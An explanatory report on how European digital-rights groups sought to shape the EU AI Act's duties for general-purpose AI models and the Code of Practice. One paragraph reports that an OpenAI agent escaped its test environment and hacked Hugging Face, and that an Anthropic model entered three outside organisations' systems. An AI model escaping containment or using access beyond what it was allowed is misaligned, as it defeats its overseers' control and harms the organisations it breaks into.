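# European digital-rights groups and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI and foundation models

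## What are the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, and who are the groups that tried to shape them?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The first draft of the law, written by the European Commission, the EU's executive, had no such chapter. Governments, members of the European Parliament, AI companies and campaigners fought over the chapter until the end of 2023. They then fought over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law.

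Digital-rights groups took part in both stages. They are non-profits that defend fundamental rights in technology policy. The EU Charter sets out these rights, which include privacy, data protection, non-discrimination and free expression.

### Models, systems and a law sorted by use

Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applications. The software company that sells it pays a large AI developer for access to a language model instead of training its own, and adds instructions, a database and an interface for the recruiter.

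Under the Act, the language model is a GPAI model and the AI developer is its provider, the company or body that develops a model or system and places it on the EU market. The ranking program is an AI system, a usable product that may or may not be built on a GPAI model. The software company is the provider of that system and also a downstream provider, because it builds on someone else's model. The employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work.

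The European Commission designed the law around systems and what people use them for. Its *AI Act* overview still describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Systems with limited or minimal risk carry few duties or none.

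A language model has no obvious place on that scale. The same model can rank applicants, write a poem or summarise a court file, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. If regulation applied only once somebody gave the model a purpose, every duty would fall on the downstream provider. If the model in the example had learned from its training data to mark down applicants with foreign names, the software company would struggle to find the cause and could hardly remove it, because the developer holds the data and controls the training. Lawmakers eventually dealt with this by regulating models and systems separately.

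### From proposal to enforcement

The main dates run as follows:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal, which has no separate duties for general-purpose models.
- 6 December 2022: the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, adopts its position. It wants some of the high-risk rules to reach general-purpose AI systems, with the details left to a later Commission act. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before.
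- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for providers of "foundation models", its term for much the same thing as GPAI models.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators reach a political deal in the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the text of an EU law.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI model providers begin to apply.
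- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to enforce those duties.

So for a year providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. According to the technology-law society SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), enforcement starts in 2026 for new models but not until 2027 for those already on the market.

### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model, with an exception for open-source releases. The consolidated text, the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four main duties:

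- Providers must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation. They hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models.
- They must give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
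- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their rights.
- They must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The training summary is the only document on this list that has to be public. Article 53 gives job applicants, journalists and campaign groups no right to see the test results. Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) and information on its architecture and use. This exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

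Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A model has high-impact capabilities when they match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". Much of the later dispute over the Code is about how seriously developers have to take the risks to fundamental rights.

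*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model adequately against cyberattack, and monitor, report and address serious incidents. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission that the model falls into this class.

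### What legal weight a code of practice has

These duties are short and general. The statute does not specify how thorough an evaluation has to be or who should carry it out, so Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging codes of practice that fill in the detail. The AI Office may invite model providers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process".

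A code under Article 56 is not law, and no provider has to sign it. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Complying with a standard would put a provider in a stronger position than relying on the code, because the provider would be legally presumed to conform. A provider that does not sign the code still has all the duties in the Act and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting them.

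The wording of a code therefore matters much more in practice than its voluntary status suggests. A signatory that follows the code can cite its compliance to the regulator, so a safeguard that the drafters leave out becomes hard to demand later. Companies also have a further incentive to sign, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

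The July 2025 Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance.

### The law in December 2026

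The EU has already amended the Act once, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the law. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, it took effect on 27 July 2026.

The amendment changed fairly little for providers of GPAI models, whose duties in Article 53 are the same as before. The old Article 56, which the Future of Life Institute has kept online, let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "a general validity within the Union". Holistic AI's copy of the amended *Article 56* no longer contains that clause, so a voluntary code has lost one way it might have become something closer to a general rule. The Commission can still write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Board has also lost some standing, since it used to assess codes jointly with the AI Office and now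 gives an opinion of which the Commission must take "utmost account".

The Omnibus made larger changes for systems, and some of them reach model developers too:

- The AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. A chatbot that a developer builds on its own model falls under this rule. The recruitment program in the example does not, since a different company built it.
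- The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain a wider permission to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, in order to detect and correct bias. It had covered providers of high-risk systems, and lawmakers extended it to providers of other systems and models, under strict conditions.
- A new ban covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. It catches tools made for the purpose, and also general image generators where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.
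- The rules for most high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, as the European Commission confirmed in July.

Lawmakers began by regulating uses of AI and added models late, but the duties for models took effect first. The developer of the language model in the recruitment example has had duties since August 2025. Under the last of these changes, the company selling the ranking program will have no high-risk duties until the end of 2027.

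Most of the best-known Western developers have signed the Code. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The current list, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28, but none of the eight names that have since disappeared belongs to a leading developer. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi reported that Meta declined to sign, and it is still not on the list. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on it either.

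The Commission has begun enforcing the rules, but so far it has only requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions concerned copyright, safety and security. According to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can also demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

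During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts model testing beyond the regulator, which would be a considerable gap because both incidents happened during tests. In November the Commission still asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As far as public reporting shows, it has not yet fined anyone or ordered a model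 off the market.

Outsiders have limited means of triggering enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool, open to any person or organisation, for alleged breaches by providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. It also describes two channels for reporting breaches by model providers, one for whistleblowers who work with these companies and one for downstream providers. It mentions no channel for members of the public or campaign groups to complain about a model itself.

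### The groups

EDRi (European Digital Rights), a Brussels-based network of several dozen civil-society organisations, coordinated many of the joint statements on the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, studies how automated decision-making affects the people subject to it. Access Now works internationally for people's rights online and follows EU legislation from an office in Brussels.

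CDT Europe is the Brussels arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit in Washington. On 16 November 2026, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial views.

Some of the groups came to AI from narrower fields. ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law in The Hague, works on the freedom to organise and to protest, and has developed methods for assessing AI's effects on human rights. ARTICLE 19, in London, defends free expression and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects it. Open Future is a think tank for the digital commons, meaning knowledge and software that anyone may use, so much of its work concerns training data, copyright and open-source models. BEUC, the umbrella body of Europe's national consumer associations,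 is not a digital-rights group but was often allied with such groups on the AI Act.

Frontier-safety advocates are mainly concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable models. They include the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in the United States that publishes the newsletter Uuk writes, as well as The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. In November 2026, the last three jointly urged EU leaders to follow up the Commission's questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

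## What did the groups want the law to require of model developers?

In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, AlgorithmWatch complained that the draft AI Act concentrated on the companies that build AI systems and required too little of the organisations that use them. Angela Müller, its head of policy, submitted an expert statement (*Sachverständigenstellungnahme*) to the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. She argued that biased training data does not explain every discriminatory result, because much depends on where and for what purpose somebody uses a system (Müller 2022). She wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before and during each new use, and to make the results public.

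The draft law sorted AI systems by use, so developers of general-purpose models escaped several of its requirements. Müller's remarks did not address these models. Between April and September 2023, several groups worked out how they wanted to close this gap. By September, AlgorithmWatch was asking for duties on both developers and deployers.

### The five considerations

In April 2023 eight researchers published a policy brief on general-purpose AI. Most of them worked for American institutions, among them the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which study the social effects of AI, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and institutions among the first signatories, and by August it counted more than 60 experts and 12 institutions. AlgorithmWatch signed too, and published the five considerations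 with notes of its own:

1. The law should define general-purpose AI broadly and not only cover chatbots and language models. The researchers recommended the Council's definition, which takes in systems for image recognition, translation, pattern detection and other generally applicable functions.
2. General-purpose models carry risks of their own. These pass to everyone who builds on the model, and nobody can deal with them effectively at the application stage.
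3. Duties should cover the whole product cycle. They should start with the original development, when the developer chooses the data and the design.
4. A developer should not be able to give up its responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. The law should not endorse narrow methods of evaluation, which could turn scrutiny into "a superficial checkbox exercise". Researchers still dispute how to evaluate these models, so civil society and other outsiders should have a say.

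These five points are principles, and they don't specify which duties a developer would have. None of them goes as far as Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, who wanted the EU to treat general-purpose models as "high risk". That classification would have made the models subject to all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

AlgorithmWatch named specific harms: discrimination, breaches of privacy, cheap disinformation, the exploitation of workers in the global South who help train the models, energy use, and a market that only a handful of companies can afford to enter. In the same statement, it refused to support the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause.

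Most of these demands depend on the claim that models carry risks of their own. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, explained the reasoning better than the brief did, in written evidence for another Bundestag hearing in May 2023. *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales* (Muller, 2023) describes the models as "singular points of failure" because, when many products run on a few models, a bias in one of them spreads to every product built on it. A job applicant whom one recruitment program marks down could then expect the same from competing programs built on the same model.

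The brief's wording was still too strong. Angela Müller had told the Bundestag that some discrimination arises only from the way an organisation uses a system. If she was right, some discrimination has to be dealt with at the application stage. By August the Mozilla Foundation had a more careful version. *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023), its letter to the Parliament's negotiators, separated risks that depend on the context of use from risks that the original developer can address best, or that only the developer can address.

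AlgorithmWatch also changed its mind about the Council's definition, which it had endorsed in April and which covers a system that "is intended by the provider" to perform general functions. By September it wanted lawmakers to remove references to the provider's intention, so that a regulator could apply the definition without having to know what the company intended. A developer that described its model as a tool for one narrow task might otherwise have argued that the rules did not apply.

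The Mozilla Foundation criticized the Parliament's text for relying on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to evaluate them. It argued that benchmarks go out of date quickly, cover only part of the risk, and are often written by the models' developers. The Parliament also wanted "independent experts" to help with testing but had not defined independence, so a company could have met the requirement by hiring a consultant who favored it. Mozilla asked for evaluation experts without current industry ties to help the AI Office write its guidance.

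### How a disclaimer could remove a developer's duties

The fourth consideration was aimed at a particular clause. The Council's plan to apply adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems stood in Article 4b of its text. Article 4c contained an exception, and the recruitment program described earlier shows how it would have worked:

1. An AI developer sells access to its language model. Customers may use the model in recruitment, so under Article 4b the developer would have to meet the adapted high-risk requirements, which in their ordinary form include examining the training data for bias. It would also have to cooperate with companies that build high-risk products on its model and give them the information they need.
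2. The developer adds a sentence to its instructions that excludes all high-risk uses. Under Article 4c, the whole of Article 4b then stops applying. The developer no longer has to check its data for bias, and it no longer has to help the companies downstream.
3. A software company builds the ranking program anyway. As the provider of a high-risk system, it has to meet every requirement itself. It has no access to the training data, and it can hardly ask the developer for help with a use that the developer has excluded.
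4. An employer buys the program and turns down a qualified applicant because of her name. The employer refers her to the software company, which does not have the data that would explain the result. The developer points to its instructions.

The Council had limited the exception. A developer had to exclude high-risk uses in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". The developer of a popular language model, for example, would have struggled to show that it did not expect anyone to screen job applicants with it. A developer that learned of misuse also had to take proportionate measures to stop it. The Mozilla Foundation's August letter and AlgorithmWatch's September brief both objected to the exception without discussing these limits, which made it sound wider than it was.

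The objection is still valid. A regulator would have had to establish what the developer had reason to believe, probably after someone had been harmed, and until then no one with access to the training data would have been required to examine it.

Developers objected to duties at the model stage. Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the Bundestag hearing in May 2023 that a company like his could neither foresee nor control what its customers did with a model. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he compared parts of the draft to making computer manufacturers responsible for the nasty letters people write on their machines.

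Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, took a middle position at the same hearing. He wanted a few minimum standards for all models, for instance on training data, and wanted most other rules to apply to high-risk uses. He also warned that Google and Microsoft could absorb the fixed costs of compliance much more easily than small European companies.

Catelijne Muller's answer to Andrulis was to apply a test from EU product-safety law, under which manufacturers must already consider the reasonably foreseeable uses of a product. If a developer could reasonably foresee that customers would use its model for a high-risk purpose, the model would count as high-risk, but the developer would not have to imagine every possible use. Muller went through the Act's high-risk requirements and found only a few that a developer would struggle to meet without knowing the eventual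 use. She also found several that only the developer could meet, because they concern how the model is built.

She also argued that passing the duties downstream would hurt the small companies that lawmakers wanted to protect, because those companies would depend on the developer for everything they had to prove. But her assessment was preliminary, and she did not examine whether anyone could meet the requirements for these models. She accepted that her test might put general-purpose models under the high-risk rules even when a customer used them for something harmless.

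### The September brief

The Parliament's June position contained much more detailed duties than the Council's. Under its Article 28b, the provider of a foundation model would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with independent experts involved
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model throughout development
- reduce energy use and make it possible to measure
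- write documentation for downstream providers and keep the technical file for ten years
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative models would also have had to adopt safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

AlgorithmWatch and the AI, Media & Democracy Lab at the University of Amsterdam held a workshop in July to work out what was still missing. Twenty-one academics and campaigners took part, including one from ECNL, though they did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. Natali Helberger, a law professor and the lab's contact for the project, had already called the Parliament's work on foundation models important and remarkable in *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog* (2023). The two organisations published the results in September as *The AI Act and General Purpose AI*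 (2023).

The groups' central demand was that both providers and deployers assess effects on fundamental rights. Providers would assess the foreseeable effects of developing and training a model, taking into account anything they later learned about its use, and deployers would assess their own use of it. Both would cover the same long list of concerns, including human dignity, non-discrimination, data protection, copyright, workers' rights, the environment and systemic risks to society. The assessments would continue until the system was retired and would involve people from the affected groups. Providers and at least the high-risk deployers would publish their assessments, independent auditors would check them, and companies that failed to do them would face penalties.

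In the recruitment case, the developer would have to ask whether its training data had taught the model to associate names with competence, and the employer would have to ask whether the program was turning down particular groups of applicants. AlgorithmWatch and the lab made these duties overlap deliberately because they feared that each company would otherwise leave the problem to another. They wanted the Act to include a general principle of shared responsibility. But they separated the two sets of duties only by each company's "respective sphere of influence", and two companies in a dispute could easily disagree about its limits.

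A large developer can dictate contract terms to a small customer, including terms that put all responsibility on the customer. AlgorithmWatch and the lab also asked lawmakers to delete Article 4c, let regulators examine whether contract terms were fair, and extend the Parliament's rules against unfair terms to contracts for foundation models. They wanted to require companies along the chain to help each other comply, and not only in high-risk areas. Deployers would have to pass information back to the provider, which would need an easy way for people to report incidents.

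AlgorithmWatch and the lab covered the people who make models, and the resources that go into them, more fully than most proposals of the time. They wanted providers and deployers to assess a system's environmental impact, publish the result and do their best to reduce that impact at every phase of the system's life. In 2022, Müller had proposed the more modest step of disclosing, on request, the resources that go into design, training and infrastructure. AlgorithmWatch and the lab also wanted the provider's duties to refer explicitly to workers' rights, and other EU laws to better protect the people who help to develop, train and fine-tune models. For writers and artists, they asked for a machine-readable opt-out that was easy to use. They also wanted lawmakers to define a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data, a phrase that survived into Article 53.

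Müller had already complained in 2022 that the draft gave people harmed by an AI decision no individual rights and no remedy. The September list would have given the rejected applicant an explanation of any decision that general-purpose AI had made or supported, the chance to consult a human, a right to object to the use of the system on her, and a remedy if a company had broken the Act. She could have used these rights against any company in the chain without first finding out whether the employer, the software company or the developer was at fault. A non-profit could have acted for her, and civil-society groups could have demanded investigations themselves.

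The reversed burden of proof would probably have mattered most to a rejected applicant. She cannot see the model, the training data or the other applications, so she can rarely prove what caused her rejection. Under the proposal, she would have had to make a plausible case that she had suffered harm. The company would then have had to prove that it had done everything it reasonably could to assess and reduce foreseeable negative effects. A company that had tested its product thoroughly could have won even if the applicant had suffered discrimination. For cases where nobody was directly responsible, AlgorithmWatch and the lab suggested that lawmakers consider other forms of compensation, but they did not describe any.

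The groups wanted academics and civil society to have a right to obtain data about general-purpose AI, so that outsiders could scrutinize it. They modelled this on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets researchers request data from the largest ones. They also asked lawmakers to make clear that the AI Act's research exemption covered people who test a model after its release.

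The groups also cared about who would fill in the law's details. In 2022, Müller described standard-setting as opaque, open to industry lobbying and hardly accessible to civil society, and said that standards bodies often lack expertise in fundamental rights. A year later, AlgorithmWatch and the lab wanted the Commission to set the method for impact assessments in a delegated act, a binding rule that the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. Experts and affected groups would help write it. The two groups accepted common specifications from the Commission for certain technical questions but rejected voluntary industry initiatives as a substitute for law.

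Several demands went beyond the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch and the lab wanted the EU to consider extending the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online companies, to providers of general-purpose AI. They also wanted the data-protection rules on automated decisions to cover decisions that such AI generates. The full list of demands fills eight pages and does not rank them or estimate their cost. These omissions may not matter much to a company the size of Google or OpenAI, but they matter a lot to a group of volunteers.

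### What open-source developers could not do

On 26 July 2023 six organisations published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They were Open Future, Creative Commons, the Microsoft-owned code platform GitHub, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and two non-profits that build open models and datasets, LAION and EleutherAI. Open Future said the Parliament's foundation-model rules had prompted the paper. Several hundred openly available models met the Parliament's definition, and some had been made by small groups without lawyers or much money.

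The six organisations did not ask for a complete exemption. They went through Article 28b and picked out the duties that a volunteer project could not realistically meet:

- A quality management system usually presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law. Volunteer projects tend to have neither.
- Independent auditors cost money, and anyone can already inspect an open model.
- Volunteers usually train on somebody else's computers, and only the owner of those computers can accurately measure the energy they use.
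- Somebody has to keep the records for ten years, but many projects have no formal organisation behind them. EleutherAI itself was a group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

EleutherAI and its co-signatories proposed two levels of duties. Every foundation model put into service or on the market would have to meet basic requirements on risk assessment, data governance and documentation, as well as the Parliament's extra rules for generative models. The remaining duties would apply only to models that companies deploy commercially or that pass a threshold that the AI Office would set and review. The proposal is not quite consistent, since the basic risk-assessment duty calls for independent experts. Presumably the groups would have accepted a version of that duty that did not require paid auditors.

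They also argued that openness achieves some of what regulators want. Their example was Lensa, an app that turns personal photographs into glamorous portraits and that produced sexualised pictures of women. A journalist could identify images in the training data that encouraged this, because LAION had published the dataset and people had built a search tool for it. She could not have traced the cause if the model had been closed.

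In its August letter, the Mozilla Foundation supported proportionate duties for open-source developers but called duties for original developers non-negotiable. It added that it did not want an exemption for its own commercial products. Hugging Face had a similar double role, since its policy director, Irene Solaiman, co-wrote the April brief with seven others. Open Future's Paul Keller and Alek Tarkowski gave written comments on the Amsterdam recommendations. People in these groups read and signed each other's papers, and there was as much disagreement within organisations as between them.

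The researchers and the open-source organisations nevertheless disagreed. In the April brief, the researchers had warned against leaving downstream companies with duties they could not meet. The open-source organisations wanted the AI Act to follow a long-standing norm in software, under which volunteers publish their code without any obligation to help its users, and the manufacturer who builds it into a product has to make that product comply.

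Suppose the recruitment company had downloaded its model from a volunteer project instead of paying a large developer for access. Under the July proposal, the volunteers would have had to document the model and assess its risks, and the company would have had to do the rest. Under the September proposal, the volunteers would also have had to help the company comply and assess the environmental impact of training on computers they did not control. The rejected applicant could also have brought her claim against them.

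One reason for putting duties on developers, given in the April brief, was that companies downstream lack access to the model and so cannot fix it. With a fully open model, those companies have access to both the model and its training data and can retrain it themselves if they have the money, so part of the conflict disappears. AlgorithmWatch and the Amsterdam lab seem to have recognised this, since they wanted to reserve the label "open source", and any special treatment that came with it, for developers who release the model, its weights and its training data under a proper open-source licence. That is stricter than the final Act, whose open-source exemption does not require releasing the training data.

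Openness helps the applicant less, who still needs somebody to sue and gains little from suing volunteers who have no money. It also does not settle how the law should treat a large company that gives away a powerful model. Under the July proposal, such a company would have had the full set of duties if its model passed the threshold, but the six organisations left the AI Office to set the threshold.

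## How did they answer the French, German and Italian plan for self-regulation in November 2023?

By the autumn of 2023, negotiators were discussing a two-level scheme much like the one Open Future and its partners had proposed in July. Spain, which held the rotating presidency of the Council and negotiated for the governments, suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models and heavier duties for the most powerful ones. The two sides seemed to be coming close to agreement at the trilogue of 24 October, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso wrote that the Spanish text included key elements of their July paper. They did not mention that, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach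 agreement on foundation models*, Spain also wanted to abolish the exemptions for open-source models.

The talks broke down within three weeks. Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk* traces the breakdown to a Council working group on 9 November, where some governments, led by France and Germany, objected to any rules for foundation models. Table.Media reported that the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting the next day because Spain no longer had a clear mandate. Kai Zenner, who worked for the German MEP Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that as he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance, but that five days later he thought the chances were even.

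### What the three governments proposed

Italy joined France and Germany, and on Saturday 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper, which the press reported the next day. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in place of rules for foundation models:

- Developers would follow codes of conduct. These could draw on principles that the G7 countries had recently agreed, and on the draft Act's article on voluntary codes.
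- Each developer would have to make a model card available, which is an information sheet about the model. The governments gave examples of what it could contain: the number of parameters, the intended use, known limits, the results of studies on bias, and the results of red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing. Best practice among developers would determine the contents.
- An "AI governance body" could help to write guidelines and could check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report breaches to it, and it would make suspected violations public.
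- Nobody would face sanctions at first.

The governments argued that the AI Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology, because the risks lie in the application. They would accept rules for general-purpose AI systems but not for the underlying models, so the Act would have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). They also rejected Spain's proposal for two levels of rules. They feared that customers would trust smaller European developers less if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which relied on a Reuters report. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reported that two such developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied their governments against the rules, and that a former French minister had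 helped Mistral.

It is not clear how mandatory the scheme would have been. Reuters described commitments that would bind a company only if it signed up, but the governments called the model card a mandatory element and did not explain what would happen to a developer that refused to take part.

In the earlier example of the recruitment program that ranks job applicants, the joint paper would have had the language model's developer issue a card with the results of its bias studies. This would have helped the software company, which might have received nothing under the Council's old Article 4c. But if the studies showed that the model marked down applicants with foreign names, the plan did not require the developer to do anything about it.

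If the developer had instead left the bias study out of the card, the software company could have reported this, and the governance body would have published the suspicion. If developers repeatedly committed such breaches and did not correct them, somebody would have analysed the failures and assessed the impact of possible remedies after an observation period of unspecified length. A system of sanctions "could" follow only after that, and only for breaches of the transparency requirements. Creating it would presumably have taken a new law, and the AI Act itself had been under negotiation for two and a half years.

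"This is a declaration of war," an unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023).

### Who can repair a model?

On 15 November, three days before the joint paper, Kris Shrishak criticised the French and German position in *Not regulating AI should be out of the question*. Shrishak was a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights organisation. He gave the example of a healthcare provider that uses a general-purpose model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives false information and harms people's health, the healthcare provider may have to fix it, but has no access to the datasets and other information it would need.

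The French and German governments said they were protecting young European companies. Shrishak replied that they were protecting a couple of start-ups to the detriment of all the small companies that build on other people's models. He cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized businesses and wanted responsibility shared fairly along the AI supply chain.

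An industry group on the other side of the dispute confirmed much of this. In its statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), with more than 400 members, agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on high-risk applications. It opposed a special class for the most capable models and any new copyright duties. But its members included many companies that use foundation models, and it acknowledged that these outnumber the developers. Without enough documentation, it warned, such companies would have to pay for costly compliance work and still face a liability risk they could not adequately manage. They might then stop buying, or switch to developers rich enough to promise to cover their customers' legal liability, and European developers would lose business in either case.

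The association therefore wanted a "regulatory regime" that clearly defined the minimum requirements and the developers they applied to. That is more than the governments had offered, although it presented itself as broadly on their side. Its position also gives some support to Shrishak's prediction, for which he had offered little evidence, that deregulation would let American companies dominate.

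The association's concession covers only part of what Shrishak wanted, though. He wanted developers to assess, document and fix the risks in their models, while the association asked only for documentation and transparency. A well-informed customer can test a model before buying it, add filters or choose another one, but still cannot retrain a closed model.

Shrishak's other example was Mistral, which in September had released a language model that it said had no moderation mechanism. Within days, someone showed that the model would give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing. This is weaker evidence that customers are helpless, because Mistral had published the model's weights and anyone could retrain it. But it does show that a developer may release a model without safeguards when the law does not require them, as one of the companies the governments wanted to protect had just done.

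AlgorithmWatch replied on 20 November with *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023). Most of the article was about the Spanish compromise, to which it raised five objections, mainly because Spain wanted to single out models by their size and performance. AlgorithmWatch's main fear about the three governments was that the whole Act would fail, leaving almost 500 million people without protection from any kind of AI system. It called this "reckless". It still proposed the shared responsibility it had called for in September.

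It also complained that the Spanish text gave regulators, civil society and affected groups no place in the forum where developers would draw up voluntary codes. This objection applies at least as well to the joint paper, under which developers' own best practice would have determined what the model cards contained.

AlgorithmWatch called the choice between rights and innovation a "false dilemma", and Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, said much the same a week later. But the conflict was real for small developers, who could not have met some of the Parliament's duties, as Open Future and EleutherAI had shown in July. The two-level scheme was an attempt to resolve that conflict, but the three governments had rejected it as well.

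### Would developers keep their word?

In Italy, the Hermes Center and five other groups sent a letter around 24 November to members of the government and parliament and to Italy's representatives in Brussels. The other five were The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights. The Hermes Center is a digital-rights organisation whose website hosts Don't Spy EU, a campaign against biometric surveillance. In Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act*, the campaigners asked why Italy was helping two countries that wanted to protect their own technology companies. They argued that Italy had many open-source software firms, and that the government should promote sustainable, ethical and democratic development that would protect them.

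The groups had found a weak point in the plan, since Italy had no obvious equivalent of Mistral or Aleph Alpha. But they did not explain how duties for model developers would help open-source firms. The duties would have given more information to firms that build on other companies' models, but might have created more paperwork for firms that publish their own.

The campaigners also reported what two large business federations that supported the plan, MEDEF in France and BDI in Germany, had written to lawmakers. The federations wanted only basic transparency duties for foundation models and feared that companies would give away trade secrets if they had to reveal how they had used protected training data. The campaigners' main objection was that nobody would be able to enforce the plan.

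On 28 November, Keller and Warso made this argument most directly, calling "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron because a rule is either mandatory or self-imposed. The point is rhetorically effective but doesn't settle much, because a law can require companies to write a code and leave the content to them. The joint paper came close to this with its model cards, but it included no penalty for companies that did not comply.

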